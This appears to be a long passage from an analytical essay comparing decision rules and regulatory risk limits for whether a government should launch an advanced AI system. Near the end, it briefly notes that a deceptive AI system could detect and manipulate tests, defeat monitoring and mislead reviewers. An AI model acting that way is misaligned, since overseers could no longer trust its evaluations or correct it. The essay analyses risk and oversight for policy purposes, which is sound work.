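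A better fix is to add up all the ways an option could lead to catastrophe and compare the total with the cut-off. This is fairly natural for existential catastrophe, since its definition already puts every such outcome into one category. But the rule still ignores differences between risks on the same side of the cut-off. Barrington describes a doctor who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000 and has two vaccines, one with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient and the other with a 1 in 1 million chance. The doctor has no reason to prefer the safer one. Likewise, with a cut-off of 3%, maximin is indifferent between launching now with a 2.9% risk of catastrophe and launching in ten years with a 1% risk.

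A fixed cut-off also takes no account of how bad the disaster is. In another of Barrington's examples, someone's car would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hit a pedestrian. If the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below the cut-off, the rule makes driving that car as acceptable as driving an ordinary one. Price's rule avoids this problem because its cut-off falls as the harm grows.

Small risks also add up over time. Seventy launches, each with a 0.99% risk, would all fall below a 1% cut-off, yet humanity would have only about a 50% chance of surviving all of them. Rendall makes the same point about taking small existential risks century after century. Barrington would consider every possibility, rule out any action whose total probability of violating a duty is too high, and choose the remaining action with the highest expected value. For AI, this amounts to a fixed limit on the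 risk of catastrophe.

### A duty under international law

If precaution is binding law, governments may not be free to choose another rule. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many experts consider extinction by AI possible, although scientists disagree about whether the threat is real.
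2. The precautionary principle, under which such disagreement doesn't excuse inaction, is a general principle of international law and so binds states beyond the environmental treaties where it usually appears.
3. The right to life in human rights law requires states to protect people from threats to their lives as well as to refrain from killing them.
4. Read together with the precautionary principle, this right obliges states to act against a threat of extinction before anyone has proved it.

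They add that existing law leaves a gap. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems, and a Council of Europe treaty covers AI and human rights, but neither directly addresses extinction.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours. The Rio wording concerns environmental damage, and a court could accept it as law in that field without extending it to software. The evidence is also a problem, because Druzin and colleagues place AI among the threats whose very existence scientists dispute. If that is enough to create a legal duty, a state may owe the same duty for many other speculative dangers, and the paralysis objection would apply to the legal argument too.

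The right to life may also support both launching and delaying advanced AI. If the technology could save most of the people who now die each day, as Bostrom argues in his 2026 paper, a state that delayed it would be failing to protect lives too. A court would have to weigh these people's lives against the lives a launch would endanger, and a duty to take precautions doesn't specify how.

Even if every step holds, the duty is only to regulate, which leaves open how much risk the regulations may allow. A government could require safety tests and a shutdown mechanism, launch the system when its best estimate of the risk is 15.5%, and claim that it had taken all cost-effective measures. Another could ban the system and cite the same principle.

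## Minimax regret, ranges of probability and risk aversion

Maximin takes no account of what a government gives up by being cautious. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed another rule that needs no probabilities but does count missed benefits. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its value in that state and the value of the best option for that state. Someone who follows minimax regret chooses the option c whose largest regret is smallest:

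minimise over c: max over s of [ max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ].

Here w(c, s) is the value of option c in state s, and d stands for any available option.

### Regret in the launch decision

If the only uncertainty is whether the AI system is safe, the regrets in the running example are as follows:

| Option | AI safe | AI unsafe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Never build | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

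The government should therefore ban the system. Maximin gives this answer however valuable success would be. Under minimax regret, the government should allow the system once V, the value of a future with advanced AI, is above 2, because missing the benefits is then worse than losing a future worth 1.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, study such rules for long-lived infrastructure investments and describe another advantage of minimax regret over maximin. In some scenarios every option does about equally badly. Such a scenario can determine the choice under maximin, but regret there is close to zero, so a planner using minimax regret can focus on scenarios in which her choice matters. They also tried both rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, with costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was about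 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under maximin. The difference is small, and the test included no disasters like extinction.

The advantage does not last once the background risk enters the table:

| Option | AI safe, no other catastrophe | AI safe, other catastrophe | AI unsafe, no other catastrophe | AI unsafe, other catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
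| Never build | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

If the AI is safe and another catastrophe is coming, a ban loses the whole future that a launch would have saved. Under minimax regret, the government should now launch for any probability of catastrophe from the launch, p, below 1. The size of the background risk does not matter either, so a one-in-a-billion danger from an asteroid would reverse the ban just as the 2% risk does. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up with "a similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of specific scenarios".

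Adding an option can also change the result. Suppose the government can also wait ten years before launching. If the system is unsafe now but more work would have fixed it, an immediate launch destroys a future worth 1.25 that waiting would have secured, so the largest regret for an immediate launch rises to 1.25. Waiting has the same largest regret, which occurs if the system is already safe and another catastrophe strikes during the delay. All three options now tie at 1.25, although the best estimate of the risk is 15.5% for an immediate launch and 1.2% for the delay.

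Adding an option that the government rejects can also reverse its choice between the others. In the two-state table, the ban wins. If a company then proposes a more ambitious system, worth 2.5 if safe and −1 if unsafe, since it might keep everyone in permanent servitude, the government rejects it because its largest regret is 2. But the proposal raises the best possible value in the safe state to 2.5, so the largest regret becomes 1.5 for the ban and 1.25 for the ordinary launch. The government now launches the ordinary system.

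This violates a principle that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a planner's approval can exploit the violation. But a rejected option can alter the choice only if it is better in some state of the world than everything already on offer. A government could guard against manipulation by refusing to consider proposals whose claimed benefits it doesn't believe, but it would then have to judge which claims are credible.

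### Regret over a range

The tables above don't use the committee's knowledge that the background risk is 2% and that p lies between 1% and 30%. The committee can use it by treating each possible value of p as a state and comparing the options' expected values in each.

In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) work through a medical choice with the same structure. A clinician can monitor a patient or treat him aggressively. Monitoring is better if he is healthy and worse if he is ill, while treatment gives the same middling result either way. She knows only a range for the probability of illness. If she monitors him, her largest regret occurs at the top of the range, and if she treats him, it occurs at the bottom. Both regrets grow in proportion to the distance from the probability at which the choices are equally good. Under minimax regret,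 she should therefore treat him if the midpoint of the range is above that threshold and monitor him if it is below.

Launching corresponds to monitoring, and a ban to treatment. If p is 30%, a launch is worth 0.875 and a ban 0.98, so the largest regret from launching is 0.105. If p is 1%, a launch is worth 1.2375, so the largest regret from a ban is 0.2575. Under minimax regret, the government should launch, because the midpoint of the range, 15.5%, is below the 21.6% threshold at which a launch and a ban are worth the same.

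This matches the answer from expected value at the best estimate, but for a different reason. The rule uses the midpoint because it compares the worst mistake in each direction. It doesn't require assuming that every value in the range is equally likely, the step that Sunstein called essentially arbitrary. But comparing the worst mistakes also makes the answer depend entirely on the two ends of the range. If the top were 43% instead of 30%, the midpoint would be 22% and the government should ban the system, even if all the new evidence concerned one unlikely scenario.

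On this version of the rule, the ten-year delay has by far the smallest maximum regret, about 0.015, compared with 0.27 for a ban and 0.37 for an immediate launch. The delay's maximum occurs if the risk from launching now is only 1% and the risk after ten years is 2%. The earlier calculation produced a three-way tie because it gave a 0.2% chance of disaster during the wait the same weight as a 30% chance of disaster from the launch. A committee that wants to use regret should therefore keep the probabilities it knows and look for the worst case only among those it disputes.

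### Weighting the states

Dominitz and Manski propose a way to make the list of states less rigid. Ordinary decision theory treats each state as either possible or impossible. They let the chooser give each state s a degree of membership, μ(s), between 0 and 1, and multiply the regret in that state by it:

minimise over c: max over s of μ(s) × [ max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ].

In the four-state table, suppose the government gives a weight of m to the state in which the AI is safe and another catastrophe is coming, and full membership, a weight of 1, to the other three. The ban's largest weighted regret is then the larger of 0.25 and 1.25 × m, while the launch's is still 1. The ban wins if m is below 0.8, so a far-fetched asteroid strike no longer decides the matter unless the government treats it as almost fully possible.

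Degrees of membership, unlike probabilities, need not add up to one, so the government can raise the weight of one state without lowering any other. The rule also meets a sensible condition. If the chooser picks an option that is best for some state, giving that state more weight never makes her abandon it.

Maximin fails this condition when Dominitz and Manski weight it in the same way. The weighted rule also ranks all options equally if every outcome has a positive value and the chooser considers some state impossible, because multiplying by a weight of zero makes that state the worst case for every option.

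The difficulty is choosing the weights. Someone who used her probabilities as weights, which isn't what Dominitz and Manski intend, would tolerate a risk of 20%, close to the 21.6% from expected value. If the weights are something else, two committee members who can't agree on p have no clear way to agree on μ. Dominitz and Manski say the main open question is whether real decision-makers will find the concept useful, and they plan to ask them.

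Dominitz and Manski also give a weight to a state called "none of the above", for dangers nobody has thought of. The chooser can't know the value of her options in that state, but she may be willing to limit how much those values differ. Suppose an unforeseen problem could make a ban better than a launch by as much as 1, but never worse. In the range version of the example, the government would switch from launching to a ban once the weight on unforeseen problems rose above about 0.26. Dominitz and Manski present this as a way to make the precautionary principle precise. It favours precaution only because it assumes that surprises count against the launch. A ban could produce bad surprises too, for example by pushing development into secret projects.

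### Rules for a set of probabilities

Another approach keeps expected value but applies it to every probability in the range. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that people whose preferences meet a weakened version of the usual consistency conditions, and who dislike unknown odds, choose as if they had a set P of probabilities and judged each option by the least favourable one:

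maximise over c: min over P of expected value of c.

Under this rule, maxmin expected utility, the government evaluates a launch as if p were 30%. The launch is then worth 0.875 and a ban 0.98, so the government should not launch. Minimax regret gave the opposite answer for the same range and values because, unlike maxmin expected utility, it takes into account how good the launch would be if p were low.

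Anderson and Zachary analyse the same calculation as a planning tool and show that it reduces to expected value if the set contains only one probability for each scenario, and to maximin if it contains every possible probability. Between these extremes, the planner can define the set by comparing how likely the scenarios are instead of giving each a probability. If the committee agrees only that a safe launch is at least three times as likely as a catastrophic one, p could be as high as 25%, and the government should choose a ban over a launch. If it agrees on at least four times as likely, p can't exceed 20%, and the launch is better.

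The rule also uses the worst case for the other options, which can make it less cautious than it looks. In the running example, the background risk is a known 2%. If the committee admitted this risk might be as high as 13%, the ban's worst expected value would be 0.87, slightly below the launch's, and the government would launch despite a possible 30% risk. The recommendation therefore depends partly on which option people admit they know little about.

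The same set of probabilities can support less pessimistic rules. One mixes the best and worst cases, in the manner of the economist Leonid Hurwicz:

value of c = α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value).

The number α (alpha) measures how pessimistic the chooser is, as the weight they put on the worst case. When α is 1, the rule is maxmin expected utility, and when α is 0.5, it gives the same answer here as using the midpoint. The value of a launch ranges from 0.875 to 1.2375, so a launch beats a ban as long as α is below 0.71. No evidence about AI could show whether α should be 0.6 or 0.8, because α describes the chooser's attitude to uncertainty.

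### When both choices are permitted

Some theorists would rather not settle the choice by picking a single probability or a level of pessimism. Under the rule called maximality, an option is impermissible only if some alternative has a higher expected value for every probability in the set. Launching is better than a ban when p is below 21.6% and worse when it is above, so both are permissible. Both remain permissible for any benefits V between about 0.99 and 1.4, because each option is still better than the other somewhere in the range of probabilities.

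When a delay is possible, the ban becomes impermissible under maximality, while the delay and, only just, an immediate launch are permissible. The first step of Stewart's proposal gives the same result.

Critics see maximality as a failure to decide, since the committee has to vote and the rule allows either vote. They often add that a person with no idea which of several forecasts is right should average them. Averaging works well for a coin with an unknown bias, where the possible biases form a natural range and there is no reason to favour one end. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that AI risk is different, because the reasons for a high estimate (such as the difficulty of controlling systems more capable than people) and the reasons for a low one (such as the chance to fix problems before they become serious) are of different kinds. Someone may judge that neither set clearly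 outweighs the other without thinking that they balance exactly at 15.5%. This is a plausible description of many people's beliefs. But maximality can't settle a dispute between two committee members who vote in opposite ways, because both votes are reasonable under the rule.

### Who sets the range

All these rules depend on the ends of the range, and there is no agreed method for setting them. Published guesses about extinction from AI run from 0% to almost 100%. If the committee includes all of them, maxmin expected utility amounts to maximin, and the government should choose a ban over a launch. If it uses the middle half of the experts' forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the range is 0.25% to 12%. Under the same rule, the government should then choose a launch, because even at 12% a launch is worth 1.1. Those forecasts concern extinction by 2100, not one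 particular launch, so they can't replace p directly. But they show that dropping the highest quarter of the forecasts can reverse the result of a very cautious rule.

Someone who opposes a launch needs only one credible report with a figure above 21.6%, so a company that wants to launch will argue that the report is not credible. Dominitz and Manski wrote in an earlier paper on AI that a decision-maker should neither assume knowledge they lack ("incredible certitude") nor ignore knowledge they have (nihilism). They now admit that this guidance is too loose to apply.

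The dispute matters less when a delay is possible, because with either range, maxmin expected utility ranks the ten-year delay, whose worst value is 1.22, above both a launch and a ban.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak objects that maximin and minimax regret both throw away everything except one extreme figure. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019), she applies a theory that counts every outcome but gives extra weight to the bad ones. It needs a probability for each outcome and a risk function, r, which describes the chooser's attitude to risk. For an option with three possible values, from worst to best u₁, u₂ and u₃, the calculation starts from the worst and adds each possible improvement:

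REU = u₁ + r(probability of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(probability of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. If r(x) = x, it is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², an improvement with a 50% chance of happening counts a quarter as much as the same improvement would if it were certain.

Buchak's example is a student who values a successful career in music at 10, one in law at 1, and failure in either at 0. She has a 10% chance of success in music and a 99% chance in law. Expected utility narrowly favours music, by 1 to 0.99. With r(x) = x², law is worth 0.98 and music only 0.1, and law would still be better if musical success were worth 90. The student is cautious because she is unwilling to stake her only life on a small chance of success, not because she values success less and less as it grows, as in Jones's model with curved utility.

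In the running example, a launch has a risk-weighted value of r(1 − p) × V and a ban has one of r(0.98). With r(x) = x², launching is better when

(1 − p)² × 1.25 > 0.98², which means p < 12.3%.

At the best estimate of 15.5%, the launch is worth 0.89 and the ban 0.96, so a chooser with this attitude would vote no. The table shows the tolerable risk, compared with a ban, for several risk functions:

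| Risk function | V = 1.25 | V = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x (expected value) | 21.6% | 90.2% |
| x² | 12.3% | 69% |
| x^2.5 | 10.4% | 61% |
| x¹⁰ | 4.2% | 22% |

Raising the exponent further brings the tolerable risk closer to 2%, the limit maxipok sets when the alternative is a ban, but never below it. An extremely risk-averse person ends up comparing only the probabilities of catastrophe, because the difference between good futures hardly matters to her. She can still rank the options when each of them could end in extinction, whereas maximin treats them all as equal.

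When the alternative is a ten-year delay, the risk function doesn't change the 1.2% limit, because both options lead to the same good future.

### Recovering the precautionary principle

Buchak uses the theory to defend precaution on climate change. She imagines a policy of unlimited emissions with a 5% chance of drastic warming and a policy of strict limits with a 1% chance. Drastic warming has a value of −10,000 for people in the future. If it doesn't happen, unlimited emissions leave them with 500 and strict limits with 0. Unlimited emissions have the higher expected utility, −25 against −100. With r(x) = x^2.5, the theory instead gives values of about −764 and −248, so it ranks strict limits higher.

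Buchak then argues that when a government doesn't know people's attitudes to risk, it should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. For example, a carpool driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to arrive late because she stopped to fix the belts. Buchak suggests, as a very rough guess, that the most cautious reasonable person cares about the worse half of the possibilities five times as much as the better half. The risk function x^2.5 comes close to this, and in the running example it gives a tolerable risk of 10.4%.

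Like the precautionary principle, the result supports costly protection against serious harms that are fairly unlikely, but large enough benefits can outweigh the danger. The theory also needs no threshold at which a harm counts as serious, and it satisfies the conditions that Martin Peterson showed are violated by several versions of the precautionary principle.

Buchak's argument is harder to apply to AI. In the climate example, future people bear the danger and gain only modestly from it. A launch also endangers people alive today, and might save many of them from dying of old age. Buchak leaves open what to do when a policy could be wonderful for present people who like risk and terrible for future people. She also leaves open how to use the theory when the probabilities are imprecise, which is the main difficulty in the launch example. The limit of 12.3% lies inside the range of 1% to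 30%, so a chooser with a settled attitude to risk still has to decide what to do about the range.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, see little reason to take other people's risk attitudes into account, unless the chooser is their legal proxy or elected representative. If these attitudes are personal judgements about how to pursue one's goals, and don't show what is good for a person, other people have little reason to act on them. An elected government may fall under the exception when it decides for its own voters, but future people have not elected it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain cases like the seatbelts by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also point out that a decision can change which people will exist. Suppose a child born now would have an uncertain life and hate risk, while a different child born ten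 years later would have a safe, merely satisfactory life and love risk. The parents should wait if they go by the first child's attitude and have the child now if they go by the second's, so the attitude of whichever child they have will count against their choice.

A decision about AI could easily have this structure, because people who grow up with advanced AI may have quite different attitudes to risk from people who grow up under a ban. The objection is serious for a government that tries to defer to the risk attitudes of the people its choice creates. It is weaker against Buchak's default, which uses one very cautious attitude for everyone whose own attitude is unknown. Buchak admits that she can't explain why caution should be the default when decision theory suggests no such asymmetry.

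### Risk aversion against survival

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that risk aversion can count against humanity's survival. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022), he considers a donor who can support one of two charities. One lowers the risk of extinction and the other works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. He measures the value of a future by the pleasure it contains minus the pain, and considers four possible futures:

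| Future | Probability if the donor does nothing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| A long mediocre future, or a shorter happy one | about 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| A billion miserable years | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

Preventing extinction makes each of the other three futures slightly more likely. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so expected utility favours the charity that prevents extinction. With the risk-averse weighting r(x) = x², the happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, while the miserable future's weight doubles to 1 in 5 million. The miserable future then counts for far more than the happy one, so under this weighting the donor should help to bring about extinction.

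With these numbers, a mildly cautious exponent of about 1.4 is enough for this result. In an earlier version, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022), he uses somewhat different probabilities and considers anyone with an exponent above 1.5, who would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species of bird than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. He then argues that even donors who like risk should support extinction, because they should give extra weight to the attitudes of the cautious people their choice affects.

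Pettigrew remains agnostic about what to conclude. He expects many readers to take the result as a refutation of the moral assumptions behind it. Someone who thinks that knowledge, art or the existence of humanity has value beyond pleasure could add that value to the happy future, and perhaps to the miserable one too. He answers that people matter in this way because of what they could achieve, and that in the miserable future they never achieve it. Others may blame the decision theory. A known objection is that it can lead someone to make two separate cautious choices when two risky choices that offset each other would have given her a better total for certain. Pettigrew replies that this happens only if she doesn't know both choices are coming, because otherwise she can plan them together.

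The result also depends on how Pettigrew divides up the possibilities. The future that he considers 99% likely is worth only a hundred-millionth as much as the best one, so nearly all the expected good comes from a very unlikely future, to which risk aversion gives almost no weight. In the running example, by contrast, a good future is likely. Suppose that humanity without AI has a 2% chance of extinction, worth 0, some chance of a miserable future worth −1, and otherwise a future worth 1. With r(x) = x², certain extinction would be better only if the chance of misery were above 28%, compared with 49% under expected value. Risk aversion lowers the threshold, but a small chance of misery still doesn't make extinction better.

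Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept for the sake of argument that avoiding a miserable future might be the overriding aim, but deny that hastening extinction would serve it. A donor could instead work directly against permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her attitude to risk, reducing the chance of a miserable future by a given amount is better if it makes good futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Peaceful extinction also seems impossible to bring about, since many people will go on wanting children. The available means, such as war, engineered diseases or reckless AI development, could leave survivors in the misery the donor fears. This is a strong reply to the practical recommendation, but it doesn't address the claim that a cautious person could rationally prefer a painless extinction if one were available.

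They also identify a problem for anyone who uses the theory to judge a delay. People usually assume that waiting is useful because it lets them learn more and gain new abilities, but a risk-averse chooser may prefer not to wait. Imagine two planets whose civilisations have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. A utopia has a value of 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. A risk-averse humanity on one planet would choose extinction over this gamble. It can end itself now, or wait for a 50% chance of becoming able to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. With r(x) = x², ending now has a value of −2 and waiting has a value of −15.5, because the new middling outcome takes more weight from the best case than from the worst. On this theory, humanity should not wait, although waiting might let it remove the gamble it dislikes. The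 example is far-fetched, but the case for delaying AI rests partly on what people would learn and become able to do in the meantime.

Miserable futures count against whichever option makes them more likely. If half of the catastrophes that a launch could cause were permanent servitude, worth −1, a cautious chooser with r(x) = x² would tolerate a launch risk of up to 8.6%, down from 12.3%. But if the launch risked only extinction, and enforcing a ban carried a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, also worth −1, the same chooser would prefer to launch immediately, even at a 15.5% risk of extinction.

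## Fixed limits on the probability of catastrophe

Safety regulators usually follow a simpler rule than maxmin or risk-weighted expected utility. They set a maximum probability of disaster, reject every design that exceeds it, and let cost and usefulness decide among the rest. With a limit L, the rule for the launch decision is:

maximise over c: expected value of c, provided that the probability of catastrophe under c is at most L.

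The cut-offs used with maximin exclude remote possibilities from the decision, but a risk below a fixed limit still lowers an option's expected value. The government therefore has a reason to prefer a 1% risk to a 4% risk even though both are within the limit.

### The limit in the launch decision

With a limit of 5%, the government can't launch now, because its best estimate of the risk is 15.5%. Never building (2%) and waiting ten years (about 1.2%) both meet the limit, and waiting has the higher expected value (1.235 against 0.98). The total risk from waiting is 2.2% at the top of its range, so the committee can choose to wait even if its members disagree about much else.

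If a delay is impossible, the tolerable risk under the fixed limit is 5% whether V, the value of a future with advanced AI, is 1.25 or 10. Under expected value, it would rise from 21.6% to 90.2%. When V is 10, the limit permits a launch with a 4.9% risk but requires the government to reject one with a 5.1% risk in favor of a ban worth 0.98, even though both launches are worth about 9.5. Anyone who trusts the estimates of p and V would do better with expected value. The case for a limit rests on distrust of those estimates, particularly of V, since people who want to launch can always argue that success would be worth more.

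A 1% limit rules out all three options, so the government needs a fallback. It could choose the least risky option, as maxipok recommends, and wait ten years. Or it could apply the limit only to the danger from AI itself. A ban then counts as having no risk, and the delay passes at its best estimate of exactly 1% but fails in the upper half of its estimated range.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

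In 1992 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a document on nuclear power that divided risks into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen, describes them as an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator in the middle region has to keep reducing the risk until the next safety measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

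*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that for British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Critics of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") say it is vague and leads to excessive caution, but it gives operators who meet the upper limit a reason to keep reducing risk.

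The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals relative to the risks people already face. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If 1 in 2,000 people near a plant died in other accidents each year, the first goal would limit prompt deaths from reactor accidents to about 1 in 2 million people a year. The goals are a policy statement, not a regulation, but they have influenced how the NRC decides whether existing plants need safety upgrades.

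| Activity | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plants, death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 (unacceptable above), 1 in a million (broadly acceptable below) | per plant per year |
| American aircraft, failures that prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | per flight-hour |
| American rockets, main launch hazards combined | 1 in 10,000 | per launch |
| Various industries, accidents killing 1,000 people | from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion | per year |

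Koessler and colleagues find that regulators usually base such limits on risks that people already accept, such as driving, or copy them from another industry, and that few carry out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year, but the limits for accidents killing 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000. In its 1992 document on nuclear risk, Britain's HSE explains that the nuclear limits need not suit other industries, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. A government therefore can't take a limit for AI from this table without deciding which activity AI resembles.

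### Numbers for AI

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept a one in ten risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor. The comparison shows how far AI is from ordinary safety standards, but people lose little when a passenger refuses to board a dangerous plane, and they might lose a good deal from a ban on AI.

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell takes one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He argues that because extinction is worse, its acceptable chance should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

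Those multiples correspond to a present risk of about 0.1%, yet the same article reports estimates of 10% from the head of Google and 25% from the head of Anthropic. The figures may differ because they cover different periods, since a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a century.

Russell's limit is also lenient by one standard, because it is based on treating extinction as only ten to a hundred times worse than a meltdown. If the acceptable probability instead fell in proportion to the number of deaths, a limit of 1 in a million per year for an accident that kills 1,000 people would imply a limit of about 1 in 8 trillion per year for an event that kills eight billion. The right multiple depends on how bad extinction is compared with a large accident, which is the same value judgement that people disagree about when they apply expected value.

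Very strict limits can increase the total danger if the government waits until a system meets them. In the timing version of the running example, the risk from a launch starts at 20% and falls by about 10% a year. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, different limits have these effects:

| Limit on the launch risk | Years of waiting | Total probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
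| 5% | 14 | 6.3% |
| 1% | 30 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 76 | 7.3% |
| 1 in a million | 122 | 11.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 168 | 15.5% |

Under the strictest limit, the AI system is almost perfectly safe at launch, but humanity has a 15.5% chance of not surviving until then. If the background risk were only 0.02% a year, the total risk over the same wait would be 3.3%. Someone who defends a limit like Russell's should therefore believe that other dangers are small, or that safety research would progress much faster than in the example.

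Koessler and colleagues don't propose a number. They argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to choose one, and that regulators would have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how cautious to be when these estimates are uncertain. The benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators used the aviation industry's revenue to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, but many benefits of AI, such as scientific advances, may not appear in any company's revenue.

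The strongest argument for a fixed limit is that it stops a company from adjusting its standard to fit the risk it finds. A company that has spent billions on a system has a strong incentive to call any level of risk acceptable, and it can't do this if it has to name the limit in advance. It may still be tempted to underestimate the risk, so motivated reasoning can distort the measurement instead of the standard.

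### Per launch, per year and per person

A limit means little until someone says what it applies to. If ten launches each carry an independent risk of 1%, the total risk is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

If each launch has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6% over ten launches and 63% over a hundred. To keep the total over a hundred launches at 1%, the risk of each would have to stay below about 0.01%. The risks may not be independent, since companies use similar training methods and their systems could share the same undiscovered flaw. If ten systems were either all safe or all dangerous for the same reason, the total risk would be 1%. A regulator who doesn't know how closely the failures are related should plan for a figure nearer 9.6%.

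Separate limits for each hazard also add up within a single launch. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of the three main hazards of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the earlier total of 90 in a million. For AI, separate limits of 1% on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would allow a total of about 3%.

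A limit on the harm a system causes within a year is easier to check than one covering its whole lifetime, but Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A system that helped someone begin such a project could still meet the one-year limit.

Limits per person are especially misleading for extinction. An event that kills everyone with a probability of 1 in a million per year exposes each person to a risk that many regulators accept for individuals. This amounts to an expected 8,000 deaths a year, but all the deaths would come at once, and nobody would be left afterwards. Regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people, and AI would need one too.

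When several companies develop AI, each can also measure its risk against the risk the others create. Suppose ten companies each add a 1% risk. The tenth finds that its launch raises the total by only 0.9 percentage points, and so barely changes humanity's prospects. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies may count their competitors' expected systems as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Each company's limit therefore has to come from a limit on the total risk, which somebody has to divide among the companies.

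### Verifying a very small probability

Even with a number and a unit, a regulator has to check that a system meets the limit. The direct way is to run independent trials and count failures. If the probability of failure in each trial is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the probability is below p, a tester needs a record so long that it would have at most a 5% chance of being clean if the probability were p:

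(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p for small p.

| Limit | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million |

Testing alone can't show that a launch meets any of these limits, because the only way to test a launch decision is to launch, and a single failure would kill the experimenters. Even the lax 5% limit would require 59 launches without a catastrophe.

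Engineers often get around this difficulty by testing parts separately. If a system has three safeguards, and each fails once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million attempts. Testers can check each safeguard with about 300 trials instead of running three million on the whole system. But the calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If a single cause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling all three, the risk is at least a thousand times the calculated figure, and the separate tests would give little sign of it.

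An AI system capable of deception might defeat both monitoring and testing, and mislead the people who review them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always be able to show its systems won't commit serious sabotage, because they may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A trial provides evidence about a launch only if the system would behave the same way in both.

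Without trials, analysts must use models and expert judgement, which are less reliable. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts to estimate each step on the way to harm. For a biological attack, the steps are having the idea, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Using separate experts makes it harder for any one person to steer the final figure, but it doesn't remove errors the experts share.

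### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe directly, so companies mostly measure what a system can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards before it goes further. Testers can measure capability far more reliably than risk, but capability is an imperfect stand-in because the danger also depends on who wants to misuse the system and how well society can defend itself.

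Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to set capability thresholds. A company would first choose a risk limit. It would then build a risk model, a map of the ways a capability could lead to harm, and use it to find the threshold, the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the company added safeguards. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform these decisions but not determine them.

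A capability threshold that isn't based on a risk limit can be too strict or too lax. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm and neglected how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. But a company that never states a probability might also be accepting a 5% risk of such harm without knowing it, and two companies with identical thresholds could tolerate very different risks.

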